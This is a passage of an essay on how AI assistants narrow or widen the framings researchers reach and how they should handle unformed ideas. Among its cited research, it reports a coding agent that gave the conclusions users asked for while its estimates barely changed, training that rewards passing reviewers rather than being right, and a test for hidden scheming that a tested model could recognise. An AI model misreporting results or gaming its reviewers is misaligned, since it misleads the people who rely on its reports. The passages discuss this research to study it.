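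Reducing a new idea to a familiar one can mislead even when the reduction is correct. According to a well-known anecdote, John von Neumann dismissed John Nash's work on games as trivial, just a fixed-point theorem. Nash's proof did rest on such a theorem, but economists went on to use his concept of equilibrium widely.

A fair test is to look for a case where the old idea and the new one have different implications. For reinforcement learning, the trick with no downside is such a case. If the researcher and the assistant both look hard and find none, the idea is probably old.

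### Why better advice can narrow a field

Suppose ten researchers each choose at random among ten framings. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that nobody picks a given framing, so on average they cover about 6.5 of the ten. Now suppose they all use an assistant that steers each of them to the same framing with 70% probability and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining nine. Somebody almost certainly picks the first framing. Each of the other nine has only a 29% chance of being picked at least once, so on average the researchers cover 1 + 9 × 0.29, or about 3.6. With this assistant, it would take 28 researchers to cover 6.5 framings on average.

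The assistant may still be giving each researcher good advice. Suppose exactly one framing will solve the problem, and the assistant's favourite has a 20% chance of being that one, with the remaining 80% split equally among the other nine. A researcher who chooses at random has a 10% chance of using the right framing, and one who uses the assistant has about a 17% chance. But the chance that at least one of the ten researchers uses the right framing falls from 65% to 43%. If the other assumptions stay the same, the assistant raises that chance only when its favourite is more than about 51% likely to be right, and researchers in a preparadigmatic field are unlikely to be that confident in any one framing.

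Researchers follow supervisors and fashions rather than choosing at random, so a young field can narrow even without AI. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that people who study language models already rely too heavily on framing them in human terms. If 70% of a field would have followed a fashion anyway, an assistant that steers people toward the same framing changes nothing. An assistant that steers them toward a different one could even help. If five of the ten researchers follow the fashion and five follow the assistant, each with 70% probability, they cover about 4.3 framings instead of 3.6.

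Some convergence is also good for a field. Eighteenth-century electrical researchers united behind Franklin's theory after he had used it to explain the Leyden jar. But researchers who use AI assistants could converge on the framing a model suggests most often before anyone has used that framing to explain anything.

### How people measure variety

The usual measure is the mean pairwise distance between texts. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way. For n texts, the measure is the mean distance across all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three texts with pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4.

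The average distance between pairs of texts can hide clusters that share a framing. In a simplified example, the distance is 0 between texts with the same framing and 1 between texts with different ones. If ten texts are split evenly between two framings, 25 of the 45 pairs differ, so the mean is 0.56. If seven share a framing and the other three each have their own, 24 pairs differ and the mean is 0.53, even though there are now four framings instead of two. Some researchers therefore also measure the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, which averages 0 for the first set and 0.3 for the second.

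Embeddings also respond to subject matter and wording, which is harder to fix. One essay might treat bacteria as agents because they are hard to fool twice, and another might treat banks as agents for the same reason. The measure would probably place these essays far apart, even though they share a framing. It would place two essays about thermostats close together even if one calls a thermostat an agent because it corrects errors and the other denies this because a thermostat has no model of the world. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research, which mostly measured variety in words or ideas and left out the structure of arguments.

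### Experiments on people's ideas

Several experiments have found that people who use the same model produce more similar work. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) compared people who brainstormed with ChatGPT and people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic creative prompts. ChatGPT users had more ideas in common with one another than Oblique Strategies users did, though each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool. A ChatGPT user who looked only at their own list would therefore not have noticed the overlap.

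*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes a similar finding by Padmakumar and He. People who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, produced essays that were more like one another and less varied in vocabulary and content.

The broadest evidence comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 effects from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random result from people using AI would be more uniform than a random result from people working alone about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

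An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated the loss at 0.86 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 73%. But de Rooij and Biskjaer included studies published up to early 2026, so their smaller figure is probably the better estimate.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks like listing uses for a paperclip. Looking for a definition of optimization that handles every case on Altair's list is more like the transport problem, which is a bad sign for conceptual work. However, few people in these experiments probably cared much about the paperclip task, whereas researchers who have spent years on a problem bring their own framings and have more reason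 to resist the first suggestion.

De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that less variety across people does not mean that individuals are less creative. They also found tentative signs that this loss of variety carries over to later tasks people do without AI, though only a few studies tested this.

### Millions of papers

If assistants were already narrowing research, it might show up in what scientists publish. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

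We can learn little about chat assistants from these figures because, as Physics World notes, the papers go back to 1980, and for most of that period "AI" meant a tool scientists used to analyse data. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes using AI as part of the research method, which can open up new questions, from using it to help search, frame and write, which can make familiar ways of presenting a subject easier to repeat.

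AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much the first role can widen research. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked more directly at the chatbot years. Using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, they measured the distance between pairs of papers by comparing how often the two papers used each word or technical term. A distance of 0 means identical usage, and 1 means no overlap. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, but the fall began long before ChatGPT, as the field converged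 on deep learning.

Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike at a faster rate after 2022, but much of this change came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the drop in variety disappeared. Comparisons of texts can therefore overstate a loss of variety if they include standard passages.

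Individual scientists may even be exploring a wider range of fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracked 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2022, 30.4% of them published in a field that was new to them, and 35.5% did in 2025. Scientists whose writing showed stronger signs of AI moved between fields more, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. The gap widened afterwards, perhaps because of the tools or perhaps because adventurous scientists adopted them sooner.

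### Two coding agents and one hypothesis

Scientists also differ in how they study a topic, and one task offers a good comparison between people and AI. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. In each run, the agent planned its own analysis, wrote the code and reached a verdict, with no memory of the other runs.

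For each statistical model a team or an agent fitted, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded up to 174 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a particular country. They defined the overlap between two models as the number of choices present in both, divided by the number present in at least one. They also repeated the task with an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

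| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical overlap between two models | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Verdicts that support the hypothesis | 8 of 72 in the full project | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, when told to find support | not tested | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code didn't settle on one standard analysis. It fitted about three times as many models as the human teams did, and its models differed from one another about as much as theirs. Codex's models shared far more of their choices than the human teams' models did. Alizadeh and colleagues still conclude that Codex matched human variety, and it did fit a similar number of models with a similar mix of results. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Claude Code limited its analysis to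 the 13 countries of an older study in half of its runs, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

Instructing Claude Code to find support for the hypothesis strongly affected its verdicts but hardly affected its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Telling the agents only that they believed in the hypothesis made no clear difference to the estimates or the verdicts.

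Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change to runs whose plans had no rule for what would count as support. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 12 of the 20 plans lacked a rule, and at least six of the eight runs with one also found support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Claude Code sometimes wrote a rule and then didn't use it, which may explain the change better. Ten of the original conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, but only two of the later ones did.

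An agent can produce varied analyses and still report whatever conclusion the user asked for, which is closer to sycophancy than to homogenization. Variety in methods therefore protects a field only if somebody looks at the estimates as well as the conclusions.

### Variety of framing is something else

All 73 teams and both agents started from the same question, so even a thousand analyses could share one framing. They could choose countries, measures and regressions, but their task did not include asking whether "support for social policy" is a single attitude, or whether immigration is a sensible place to look for its causes.

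Variety of topics doesn't guarantee variety of framings either. The schools that argued about light before Newton all wrote about light, eyes and colours. A comparison of their technical terms would have put them fairly close together, and the result might hardly have changed if all but one school had died out. A scientist who brings the same framing to four new fields adds to the variety of topics while making those fields more alike. The flat lines for mathematics and physics are good news about topics, but they can't rule out a loss of framings.

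*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that researchers who use similar models will end up with the same framings and the same baselines for comparison. It adds that models learn mostly from mainstream English-language work, so people who rely on them to review the literature may never come across an unorthodox approach published elsewhere. These claims are plausible, but the paper offers no data to support them.

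Some evidence concerns opinions, which are at least related to framings. Sourati and colleagues review studies in which models mostly reproduced mainstream views. When users asked for other perspectives, the models could supply them, but often gave roughly the average opinion of a group or a stereotype of that group.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring framing, in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They had ten models write 45,000 research ideas on 15 topics in machine learning, and separately measured the variety of each part of an idea, including the motivation, which states the problem and why it matters. When the models worked from a paper and its references, the mean distance between motivations was 0.274 for ideas that started from the same set of papers and 0.369 for ideas that started from different sets.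 The papers a model works from therefore seem to affect how it frames a problem as well as how it proposes to solve it.

Even this evidence is not enough for a preparadigmatic field, because two motivations can differ simply by being about different problems, and no human researcher helped write them. The experiments with people show that assistants can narrow the range of ideas, and there is a good argument that they would narrow framings too, but none of these studies compared the framings that researchers reach with and without an assistant.

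### What has widened the range of ideas

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* that personalizing suggestions did not, on its own, make them less similar across researchers. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to suggest research directions for 95 AI researchers, and measured how similar each suggestion was to the closest one for anybody else. The average similarity was 0.704 when the model had only a biography and a list of publication titles, and 0.706 when it had a detailed profile of each person's work. People in the same subfield have similar profiles, so the model made similar suggestions.

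Generating five suggestions per person and picking the best fit for each researcher reduced the similarity to 0.663. Also penalizing repetition reduced it to 0.608. The penalty lowers a suggestion's fit score by 0.2 times its similarity to the closest suggestion already chosen. For example, a suggestion with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66, so it ranks below one with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.40, which scores 0.68.

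The average fit barely changed, but Claude Haiku both wrote the suggestions and judged their fit, and the 95 researchers didn't rate them. Sixteen AI researchers did compare groups of suggestions without knowing their source. They preferred the full system's suggestions more often than those based on short biographies, for both quality and variety.

This remedy requires a record of what everybody else has received, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. Random choice could achieve part of the same effect without any coordination. If the assistant in the invented example picked at random among the ten framings, the researchers would again cover an average of 6.5 of them. But each researcher's chance of having the right framing would return to 10%, so people might prefer an assistant that favours its best guess.

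A stronger model may not reduce similarity. When Xu and colleagues replaced Haiku with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 for writing suggestions, and simply picked the best fit, similarity rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Wang and colleagues found that similarity fell slightly between the 2025 and 2026 versions of four open-weight models when the models worked without papers, though results varied a lot between model families.

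An individual user can also ask for several answers at once. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026), three models produced sets of 150 stories, slogans or uses for everyday objects. Telling a model to make each answer stand out from others it might give raised the mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings by 0.04 to 0.06, while increasing the text processed by only about 10%. Having the model first plan five broad directions and then write 30 answers in each worked better. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this raised the distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. Automatic measures of quality didn't fall. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that these measures are no substitute for human judgement and that embedding distances can miss differences that matter to people.

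For conceptual work, the equivalent would be to ask for five framings before asking for any definition. A single researcher would probably see more options this way. But if everyone gets the same five, ten researchers who each pick one at random will never cover more than five framings between them, though their average of about 4.5 is still better than 3.6.

Giving a model different sets of papers to read can make its ideas more varied. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, giving a model a single set of papers made its ideas 5.6 to 17.9% less varied than giving it none. When they pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10.2 to 18.1% more variety than no papers. The paper at the top of the list had 22 to 35% of the measured influence, compared with 12.5% if all eight papers had equal influence. So two colleagues who give an assistant the same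 reading list are likely to get related ideas, and either could get more distinctive ones by putting an unusual paper first. The advantage may be temporary, because with the 2026 models, ideas were on average slightly less varied with papers than without them.

Consulting several models may not give researchers much more variety. Dolan reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did about as well as a typical person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When Wenger and Kenett increased the models' randomness to get more variety, the models produced nonsense. Another model can still catch a mistake, and *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) recommends using several for that purpose. It also warns that with more answers to choose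 from, researchers may pick whichever one supports what they already thought.

De Rooij and Biskjaer compare homogenization to fixation, a long-known psychological effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. If they are right, researchers should write down their own framing before seeing the assistant's. None of these studies tested this practice, but it takes almost no effort.

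If the researcher shows the assistant that framing straight away, the assistant may defer to it. Ten assistants that each flatter a different researcher would preserve ten framings but give nobody a reason to drop a bad one. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the note private until the assistant has offered its own framing, then asking for a case where the two framings lead to different conclusions.

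## What should an assistant do in a conversation about an unformed idea?

Even a researcher who keeps a private note usually sends the assistant an unfinished first message. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) describes how his brother once told Bing something like "I'm thinking about making an RPG" (a role-playing game). Bing replied with a reasonable list of things to consider, but his brother already had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished explaining it, so the advice was too generic to help. Demski thinks Bing should have asked what kind of game he wanted to make.

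### Collaborator, prosthesis, recorder or delegate

Demski compares today's chat models to a nervous intern in the first week of a job, who runs off to write a report at the slightest hint. He would rather have a collaborator that listens until the general shape of the request is clear before producing anything. He doesn't want one that only listens, though. He complained that the Claude models he used before 2024 agreed with everything and repeated his own points back to him.

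He gives several reasons why companies keep building the intern. It is easier to train, because a model can learn to make whole pictures from a collection of finished ones, while learning to help with edits can take more complicated data. It is also easier to imagine, because you can picture a button that does what you want without a theory of how experts work. And it appeals to the people who control budgets. His brother's boss can't wait to get code by pushing a button, but his brother, who works with the code, can see what the button would miss.

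The best argument for the collaborator is that explaining an unformed idea is part of the research. Altair explains his ideas to other people to find the gaps in them, and an assistant that answers his first sentence with a report interrupts him before he gets that far. Demski also wants the user and the assistant to learn from each other. A thumbs-up teaches a model very little, so he imagines highlighting a faulty passage, writing a correction and previewing how it would change later answers.

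Some alignment researchers have asked for a "neocortex prosthesis" rather than a conversation partner. It would extend their own thinking with more imagination, knowledge and mathematical skill than they have, and they could apply it to any problem with very little effort. It could also act as an assistant if they wanted one to talk to. Such a prosthesis is attractive for conceptual work because many half-formed thoughts never make it into a message. A person has to turn a hunch into a sentence before sending it to a chatbot, and the sentence may already get it wrong.

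One worry is that people trying to make AI more powerful would use the prosthesis too. Its supporters answer that it would be hard to learn, so it would spread slowly. A bigger problem for conceptual work is that a tool that continues your thoughts will also continue your mistakes. The more smoothly it continues your thoughts, the harder it is to notice where your own thinking stopped.

Live Conversational Threads, a tool by Aditya Adiga of the research group Groundless AI, stays in the background while people talk. It splits their conversation into threads, summarizes each and draws a graph of how they connect. Anyone can mark a possible insight, aloud or on the screen. Later, somebody else can describe their research interests and have AI turn the marked insight into a diagram or proof that suits those interests, as in live theory.

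Adiga argues that asking AI for answers trains people to be passive. Even a long dialogue doesn't fully solve this, he says, because people forget that treating AI as something to talk to is a choice. He hopes his prototype tool will help researchers stay with an ambiguity a little longer, which is an advantage over a chatbot that has to reply to every message. But the tool's summaries are less neutral than they look. If it files a remark about being fooled twice under "reinforcement learning", it has replaced the idea with a familiar one while nobody was paying attention. Adiga has no evidence yet that the tool improves anyone's research.

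An assistant acting as a delegate takes a question away and returns with finished work. OpenAI formerly planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power, which Demski thinks could easily go wrong. He writes that someone whose whole approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research is solving for X in "use AI to accelerate X". He would pair engineers with safety researchers who already have their own approach and could test the AI tools on it.

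The case for delegation is stronger than this suggests. The intern's report was annoying because it was generic and took time to read. If Bing had instead returned four different games, each worked out in detail, Demski's brother might have recognized the closest one at once and said what was wrong with it. When drafts take little enough effort to produce, an assistant can use them to ask what the person has in mind. It would also be silly to collaborate on the kind of physics calculation that GPT-6 Astra finishes for under $3.

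A delegate might not need to understand the researcher's idea. Agent foundations needs a good definition of an agent, whether or not it is the one Altair was trying to express. If a model produced a definition that handled every case on his list and explained something that had puzzled everyone, few people would mind that it hadn't understood his idea first.

This argument depends on the model having good taste in problems and concepts, which the physicists who tested Astra found lacking in current agents. It also depends on someone being able to recognize a good concept. Researchers with their own approach are probably better at that, so Demski's advice still applies even if delegation turns out to work better. For now, an assistant should listen while the idea is unformed and take over the parts whose results can be clearly checked. Models will probably take on more of the work as they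 improve.

### Moves, and when they fit

When a researcher has offered only one loose sentence, the assistant should usually ask for cases before it offers a definition. It can ask "What did you see that made you think of this?", which is easy to answer, or "What looks similar but doesn't count?", which is harder but often more useful. One or two cases are enough at first if the researcher is sure about them and they are simple enough to work through by hand. If the researcher already has a list of cases, as Altair would, the assistant shouldn't make them recite it.

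After the researcher has said a bit more, the assistant can restate the idea and ask, "What did I leave out?" This gives the researcher something to look for, whereas it is too easy to say yes to "Is that right?" The restatement should keep the researcher's own words, including the odd ones, because the trouble in the conversation about agents began when the assistant replaced "fool" with "perturb". Restating the idea after every message turns into the habit that Demski disliked.

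Sometimes a sentence has two readings and the assistant can't tell which one the researcher means. "You can't fool an agent the same way twice" could mean that an agent never falls for an old trick, or only that it becomes harder to fool. The assistant should offer both readings, along with a case where only one is true, such as a person who falls for the same card trick every year but takes a little longer each time. It should also acknowledge that the researcher may mean neither.

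A counterexample is useful once the researcher has made a definite claim. If the assistant offers one before then, the researcher may end up defending a claim they never meant to make. When there is a claim, the assistant should say how much of it the counterexample refutes. The example of the uncle, for instance, refutes only the word "can't".

It helps to name the nearest known idea early. Because the assistant may be mistaking the user's idea for that one, it should also say how the two seem to differ, or ask. It should look up its references rather than leave that to the user, now that assistants can search for themselves. When Demski asked earlier models for papers on very niche topics, they usually invented them, and he often couldn't tell until he searched.

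Any notes should show who contributed what. Two columns are enough, one for the researcher and one for the assistant. A phrase the assistant introduced should stay in its column even after the researcher starts using it. In the conversation about agents, the researcher's column would have contained one sentence and a worry that the idea was trivial. The assistant's column would have contained Perturbation Memory Theory and everything in it. Keeping this record matters most if the assistant has memory between conversations, because in June it may treat its own guess from March as something the researcher believes.

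The assistant can also say that an idea isn't ready to judge. This claim about the idea can be wrong, so the assistant should say what is missing. For example, perhaps nobody has found a case where the new idea and its nearest rival lead to different conclusions.

### A conversation about "sticky" goals

Suppose a researcher who trains small AI agents writes, "Some learned goals seem sticky. You train for something else and they don't really go away." A learned goal is what a system comes to pursue through training, which may differ from what its developers rewarded.

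In a poor reply, the assistant calls this a profound observation and names it Goal Inertia. It defines a goal's stickiness as the number of training steps needed to remove the goal divided by the number needed to instil it. Then it lists sticky goals in people, companies and ant colonies, and offers to draft a paper's introduction.

The formula looks sensible and would be easy to measure, but it may give a low score to exactly the kind of goal the researcher had in mind. Suppose an agent learns a goal in 1,000 steps, appears to lose it after 100 steps of further training, and then shows it again in a new setting. Its stickiness is only 100/1,000, or 0.1. The assistant chose one reading without mentioning others. Its offer to draft a paper makes things worse, because it moves the conversation to writing up, where models tend to defer more to the user.

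A better reply is much shorter: "Do you mean the goal takes much longer to train out than it took to train in, or that it seems gone and then comes back? What did you see that made you pick the word 'sticky'?" The assistant doesn't praise the idea, because it doesn't yet know what the idea is. The two readings imply different things about the agent in the last paragraph, so the assistant will learn something from the answer.

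The researcher answers that neither is quite right. She trained an agent to collect coins in a set of mazes, then retrained it in the same mazes to collect keys and ignore the coins. It switched quickly, but in a new maze with both coins and keys, it went for the coins.

The assistant restates this in her words: "So the coin goal came unstuck in the mazes you retrained on, but it was still stuck in the new one. What does that leave out?" It also raises the nearest known idea, that the agent may have learned to collect keys only in the retraining mazes and the retraining failed to generalize. If that is all she means, she doesn't need a new word. She replies that she also means the first goal has a special hold on the agent because the agent learned it first.

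The assistant can now test her claim. It points out that neural networks often lose an earlier skill when trained on a new one (catastrophic forgetting), so learning a skill first doesn't always make it last. It asks whether she thinks goals behave differently from skills. She doesn't know, and hadn't thought of them as separate.

The assistant then suggests training a second agent in the opposite order, on keys first and then coins. If each agent goes for the goal it learned first in the original training once it is in the new maze, that supports her claim. If both go for the coins, coins may just be easier to spot.

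When she asks whether the idea is any good, the assistant says it's too early to judge, because one agent trained in one order can't distinguish between these explanations. It adds that if it had to bet, it would bet that the coins are easier to spot. It leaves short notes in two columns. Hers lists "sticky", the coin maze and the special hold of the first goal. The assistant's lists the two readings that didn't fit, the failure to generalize, catastrophic forgetting, the swapped order and the bet.

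This version has faults too. A less confident researcher might have picked one of the two readings out of politeness, so the assistant would have done better to ask what she saw before offering either. The assistant also moved quickly to an experiment, which worked only because she had agents to train. With Altair's bottle cap, it would have had to continue with cases and arguments.

Training the second agent is an excellent job for a delegate, which could train fifty agents in each order overnight instead of one. But even a very intelligent delegate would have known nothing about the maze from her first message alone. It would have had to ask her, read her experiment logs or listen in on her conversations with colleagues. As models get better access to researchers' files, they may need to ask less often.

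### When the questions get in the way

Experts have little patience for an assistant that keeps asking what they mean. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong and how much time a wrong guess would waste. Suppose four readings of a request are equally likely, a report on the wrong one wastes ten minutes, and answering a question takes one. If the assistant guesses, it is wrong 75% of the time and wastes 7.5 minutes on average. If one question raises its chance of being right to 90%, the average loss falls to two minutes, one for the question and one for the remaining mistakes. A second question would take another minute and could save at most one, so the assistant should start the report after the first.

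If an expert can recognize and discard a wrong report in two minutes, guessing takes 1.5 minutes on average and asking takes 1.2, so asking saves little time. This estimate leaves out the risk that a wrong report will fix its framing in the researcher's mind, which is a reason to ask one question anyway, provided the answer would change what the assistant does next. For anything less important, the assistant can state its assumption and carry on.

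Another fair complaint is that an assistant can avoid committing itself by only offering interpretations and asking for cases. A chatbot may have good reasons to keep its political opinions to itself, but a researcher who asks whether a definition works wants an answer. Saying "not ready to judge" can also be a way to avoid giving one. The assistant in the example therefore named the missing evidence and then said which result it expected. The researcher can argue with that prediction, and if the second agent goes for the keys, both of them will know it was wrong.

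Novices and experts also need different things. Demski suggests that models help beginners more than experts, because an experienced programmer can already write the code that models are good at. He wonders whether he finds models useful for programming and useless for his research just because he is a better safety researcher than programmer. When a beginner brings a new idea, an assistant can often help most by naming the known version of it, explaining it and suggesting something to read. An expert probably knows that version already and would get more from a counterexample.

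Beginners are easier to talk out of a new idea than experts are. If the assistant says that "sticky" goals are just a failure to generalize, an expert can say what that description misses, but a student may assume that the assistant knows better and drop the idea. So with a beginner, the assistant should be especially careful to explain how the new idea differs from the existing concept as well as how it resembles it. The assistant can ask about someone's level, or offer the short version first and expand it on request, but it shouldn't guess from their spelling or tone.

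### What developers ask of their models

Several of these moves resemble what developers already publicly ask of their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the revision because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

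*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to unformed ideas. OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, "optimizes for immediate approval", or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a person might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully, and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. If an assistant expects the researcher to give up on "sticky" within a week, it can tell her why, but it shouldn't quietly drop the word from her notes.

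*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. Models should approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. So the researcher could ask for the strongest case that goals are sticky and get it, but the model shouldn't argue for that view just because she is enthusiastic about it.

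*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's new rules on context and independent thinking. OpenAI asks the model to keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, which is the idea behind the two columns. If doing a task for the user would conflict with their learning a skill they want, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing the work over and doing it together. It also shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. These rules would suit a beginner who wants to learn conceptual work, and they leave an expert free to delegate.

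In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who previously asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and refusing outright as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. A researcher could similarly ask an assistant not to let her write axioms before she has a list of cases. If she then demands axioms without the list, the assistant should remind her of her earlier request and let her decide.

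Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems to have this weakness, since few people would defend either extreme. The right response would be less obvious if the researcher had a bad list of cases. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI, as part of removing guidance on style, has played down the instruction to be curious, which used to have its own section. He is surely right that curiosity is more than style in a partner for conceptual work, though a model that was curious about everything would again ask endless questions.

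OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends user autonomy by arguing that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. Much the same worry applies to concepts. If a popular model quietly steered every user toward one definition of optimization, one company's training choices could largely settle a question the field is still debating.

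Anthropic relies more on describing the character it wants. Its *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude and discusses the model in terms normally used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document explains at length what the company intends and why. Mowshowitz contrasts this approach with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the October revision may have made the two more different.

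Rules and explanations can both help an assistant discuss an unformed idea. A rule works well for keeping the assistant's guesses separate from the user's statements, because anyone can check a transcript for this. But it would be very hard to write a rule for when a counterexample comes too early, or when a researcher's odd word is worth keeping. A model has to judge those from the conversation, and an explanation of why people value independent thinking may help it more than another instruction would.

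Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so researchers shouldn't count on such help by default, but they can ask for it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI deliberately leaves many details of style and interaction to the user's preferences. A researcher could give the assistant a standing instruction to ask for a case first, keep her words, put its own contributions in a separate column and finish with a bet.

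## How could good conceptual help be trained when answers are hard to grade?

A standing instruction may not be enough to make a model ask good questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) told a small model to ask follow-up and clarifying questions, and it became slightly better at helping simulated users write articles. But it also asked questions when nothing was unclear, and one person who tried it complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A model probably needs training to tell when a question is worth asking, and developers can't train it without some way to score its replies.

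### What approval does to the remaining mistakes

Developers could train a model on which replies experts prefer, as in RLHF. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates the model's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Suppose a model writes 100 arguments. Sixty are sound, 20 contain a slip in the logic and 20 rest on a bad assumption. A reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the bad assumptions, so she approves 60 sound arguments, 2 with slips and 18 with bad assumptions. If developers train the model to write like the approved 80, 75% of its next arguments will be sound, 2.5% will contain slips and 22.5% will rest on bad assumptions.

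The model has improved, but much less than it seems to the reviewer. She now rejects 4.5% of its arguments, down from 20%, but its real error rate has fallen only from 40% to 25%, and nine out of ten remaining errors are the kind she usually misses. Another round of the same training would lower the error rate only to about 21%. This model only copies arguments that passed her review. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for finding new ways to pass, so bad assumptions could become more common if they make arguments more convincing.

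Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent writes a test for hidden scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model taking the test can tell from the filename what it is. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a human reviewer may not check for it.

More reviewers help only if they miss different things. If ten AI reviewers each independently overlook a flaw 30% of the time, the chance that all ten overlook it is about six in a million. If they are ten copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%. Adding human reviewers helps, but people trained in the same field share blind spots too.

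Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about safety assessments of powerful AI, where developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices an error in the assessment. A wrong definition of optimization is less urgent to correct. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields later work eventually corrects bad judgements, as it did with the aether. But a correction that takes decades comes too late to train on, so developers trying to train a good conceptual assistant have the same problem, even though less is at stake.

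### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Experiments and proofs provide strong feedback on some of it, and he is optimistic about automating that part. For what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and he considers their record at judging it fairly weak. (Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research by his definition, because people could test its predictions.)

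Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging research that is hard to check. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how well people judge arguments with different kinds of AI help, using questions whose answers only the experimenters know. He also expects companies to work on the problem anyway, because they want AI to do biology and business strategy, which also need judgement.

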